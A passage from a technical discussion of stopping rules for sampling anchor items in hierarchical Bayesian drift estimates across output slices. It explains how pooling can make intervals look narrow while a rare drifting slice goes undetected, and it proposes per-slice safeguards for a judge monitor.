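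Those tests compare overall scores, so they do not show whether smaller slices within a group had enough data. The paper warns that coarse groups can obscure differences in performance. Suppose a developer treats all 40 slices as one group and the items' changes have a standard deviation of 0.20. A 97% interval of width 0.05 for the average change then requires roughly 300 items, or seven or eight per slice if the slices are equally common. A slice that makes up one output in 200 would have only one or two items when sampling stopped.

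Separate groups for each slice prevent this, and in the software each group stops independently. The problem returns if a developer applies the rule to intervals pooled across slices, which, as in the earlier example, are too narrow for the drifting slice. The standard deviation of a slice's drift, given the data, is

1/√(1/τ² + n/σ_d²)

A slice's posterior standard deviation cannot exceed τ, even with no anchors. In the running example, τ is 0.024, so the 95% interval is never wider than 0.093. A rule that stops collecting anchors once the interval is narrower than 0.10 would therefore stop in every slice before collecting any.

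A stricter stopping rule has the same flaw, though less severely. To reach a width of 0.08, the pooled interval needs 25 anchors and the direct interval needs 96. At 25 anchors, the average estimate for the drifting slice is 0.042, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.082, so sampling stops while the true drift of 0.15 is well outside the interval. Most of the apparent precision comes from the 39 stable slices. As those slices accumulate data and the estimate of τ falls, the slice with the fewest anchors can reach the stopping width without any new observations of its own.

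The stopping rule does not change the conclusions a Bayesian draws from the data if the model is right. But the normal model is wrong about the slice in question, and stopping early forgoes the data that could have corrected it. The paper also reports a simulation in which its 94% intervals for pass/fail scores contained the true value only about 80% of the time. A narrow interval can therefore be inaccurate even without pooling across slices.

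The software does have a safeguard for rare successes. When estimated performance falls below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so sampling continues longer. A judge monitor needs a similar safeguard for rare slices, such as a minimum number of items in each. A stronger rule is to stop only when the slice's own data, without shrinkage, rule out the smallest drift the developer is unwilling to miss. Because the developer repeatedly checks whether to stop, the limit on drift should come from a sequential test like the e-processes described earlier.
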